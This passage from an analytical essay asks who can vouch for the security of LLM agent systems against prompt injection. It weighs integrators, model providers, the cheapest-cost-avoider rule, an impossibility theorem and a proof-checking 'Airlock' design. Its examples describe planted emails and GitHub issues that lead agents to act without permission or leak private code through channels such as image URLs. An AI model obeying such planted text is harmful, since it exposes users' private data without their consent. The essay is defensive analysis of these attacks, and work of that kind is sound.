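But the integrator may be an ordinary user. In Invariant's demonstration, a person connected one company's server to another company's chat application. That person had no test results for either product and could not inspect the model. Making such users responsible would have the same effect as the user-configuration disclaimer.

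Supporters of this answer can reply that the duty should fall on whoever sells or promotes the combination, and that suppliers must publish the assumptions their products depend on. This works well for GitLost, where GitHub sold a ready-made system of agent, server and workflow, but less well when users combine tools that no company has tested together. The maker of the client could at least warn those users that the combination is untested when they add the second connector.

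### The model provider as owner of the claim

Every attack of this kind needs a model that follows planted text, and one model may serve thousands of applications. When the provider improves the model, all of them benefit, while each integrator can fix only its own product. The large measured differences between models also show that providers can do a great deal to prevent these attacks.

But a model provider does not know which actions a particular user has authorized, and training a model to resist attacks can make it worse at judging this. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested SecAlign, a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 trained to resist prompt injection. In one test, the user asked only for a summary, but an email falsely claimed that the assistant had permission to reply. SecAlign replied in 88.2% of cases, compared with 54.0% for the original model. In another test, which asked the models to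 flag suspicious emails, SecAlign caught 54.6% of the attacks, while the original caught 89.8%. Both models are older and the tests covered only one training method, so the results show that such training can have side effects, but not that it generally does.

A provider has a stronger case if it promises only a tested failure rate against attackers who adapt, and states what those attackers knew. An integrator could use that figure in an argument about the whole system, but still could not treat the model as a secure barrier, because Rushby's rule requires other parts to contain the damage when the model fails.

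### Whoever can cheaply close a channel

The repairs to ChatGPT and Copilot Chat suggest a more practical rule, that the company able to block a leak at the lowest cost should do so. Legal scholars call such a party the cheapest cost avoider. Companies can apply the rule without agreeing on whose flaw it was. Limiting Claude's file uploads to the user's own account would have been one such repair.

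However, OpenAI's repeated repairs showed that closing one channel does not mean the others are closed. Chu (2026) argues more broadly, in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, that a control in one layer of an agent, such as its memory or its tools, cannot detect an attack confined to another layer. Harm can also arise from a series of actions that are each authorized.

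Software can stop a leak without detecting the attack, because stolen data has to leave somewhere. Blocking image URLs, for example, works whichever layer the attack came through. But this defense of the rule depends on someone having a complete list of the ways data can leave, and the companies closing individual channels have no reason to compile one. They may also disagree about which fixes are easy to adopt. Lockdown mode may be easy for GitHub but disruptive for a project that relies on outsiders' bug reports. The rule is therefore a good way to decide who should repair a known leak, but it doesn't make anyone responsible for vouching for the whole system.

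### Whether anyone can honestly make the claim

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian give a reason to think that nobody can vouch for the whole system. They start from contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, which judges a flow of information by the norms of its setting. Sending a contract to a colleague may be appropriate if the user approved it and wrong if the approval was forged. An agent that cannot check the approval cannot distinguish the two cases, because the email is the same in both.

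Their theorem concerns two situations that look identical to the agent, one in which an action is appropriate and one in which an attacker has created the same appearance. Let *p* be the probability that the agent takes the action. It then carries out the attack with probability *p* and wrongly refuses the legitimate request with probability 1 − *p*. These error rates add up to 1, so at least one is 50% or more. A more capable model does not change this result, because the information needed to tell the two situations apart is missing.

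The mathematics is simple and correct, but the paper's title goes further than the theorem. The theorem applies only where such a pair of situations exists, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say they have not proved that one exists in every deployment. Whether one exists depends on what the agent can verify, what the attacker controls and which norm applies. If the agent can ask the user or check a cryptographic signature, the two situations may no longer look the same. The researchers' email test did not let the agent ask the user.

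The theorem also allows a firm security claim if the agent is restricted. In the GitHub example, a maintainer might want a public pull request that quotes private code, and a stranger's issue might imitate that request. The owner can set *p* to zero by blocking every public post after the agent has read a private repository. The stranger then can't get private code by that route, but the maintainer has to publish the code by hand. Someone could therefore honestly vouch for limits on data leaving, but perhaps not also for the agent doing everything its user wants.

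Defenders of the pessimistic view can reply that people buy agents for the tasks such a block prevents. More autonomy means more requests that nobody has checked, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian expect these ambiguous situations to become more common. This forecast is persuasive for general-purpose assistants, but less so for an agent that sorts bug reports, which rarely needs private code.

In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) show how a claim about a system could hold even if its model is misled. Their design places a program called the Airlock between an agent and its tools. The people involved first write a contract in formal logic. Before each action, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the action complies with the contract, and the Airlock blocks any action without a valid proof.

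In their example, an agent arranges a family's trip under a contract that allows the family's passport to go only to a named consulate. A planted email tells the agent to send the passport elsewhere. The agent cannot prove that this respects the contract, so the Airlock blocks the transfer without needing to recognize the email as an attack. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the contract holds even if the agent is malicious, as long as the proof checker, the Airlock's software and the descriptions of the tools are correct.

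Those conditions resemble the assumptions in the GitHub table, but here the parties must deal with each one openly, by proving it, assigning it to a named party, reducing the risk through testing or monitoring, or accepting the risk. Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge that a badly written contract can permit the wrong thing, and they have not yet tested whether agents can find the proofs quickly enough for everyday work. If an outside company runs the model, that company still receives whatever the agent reads.

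In the GitHub example, the contract could require that private code reach only people who may already read it. GitHub would have to show that its server correctly reports who can read each repository. The client's maker would have to show that no picture, link or other connector bypasses the check. The token owner would have to decide whether that protection is worth the public posts it blocks, and a named person would have to accept any remaining risk.
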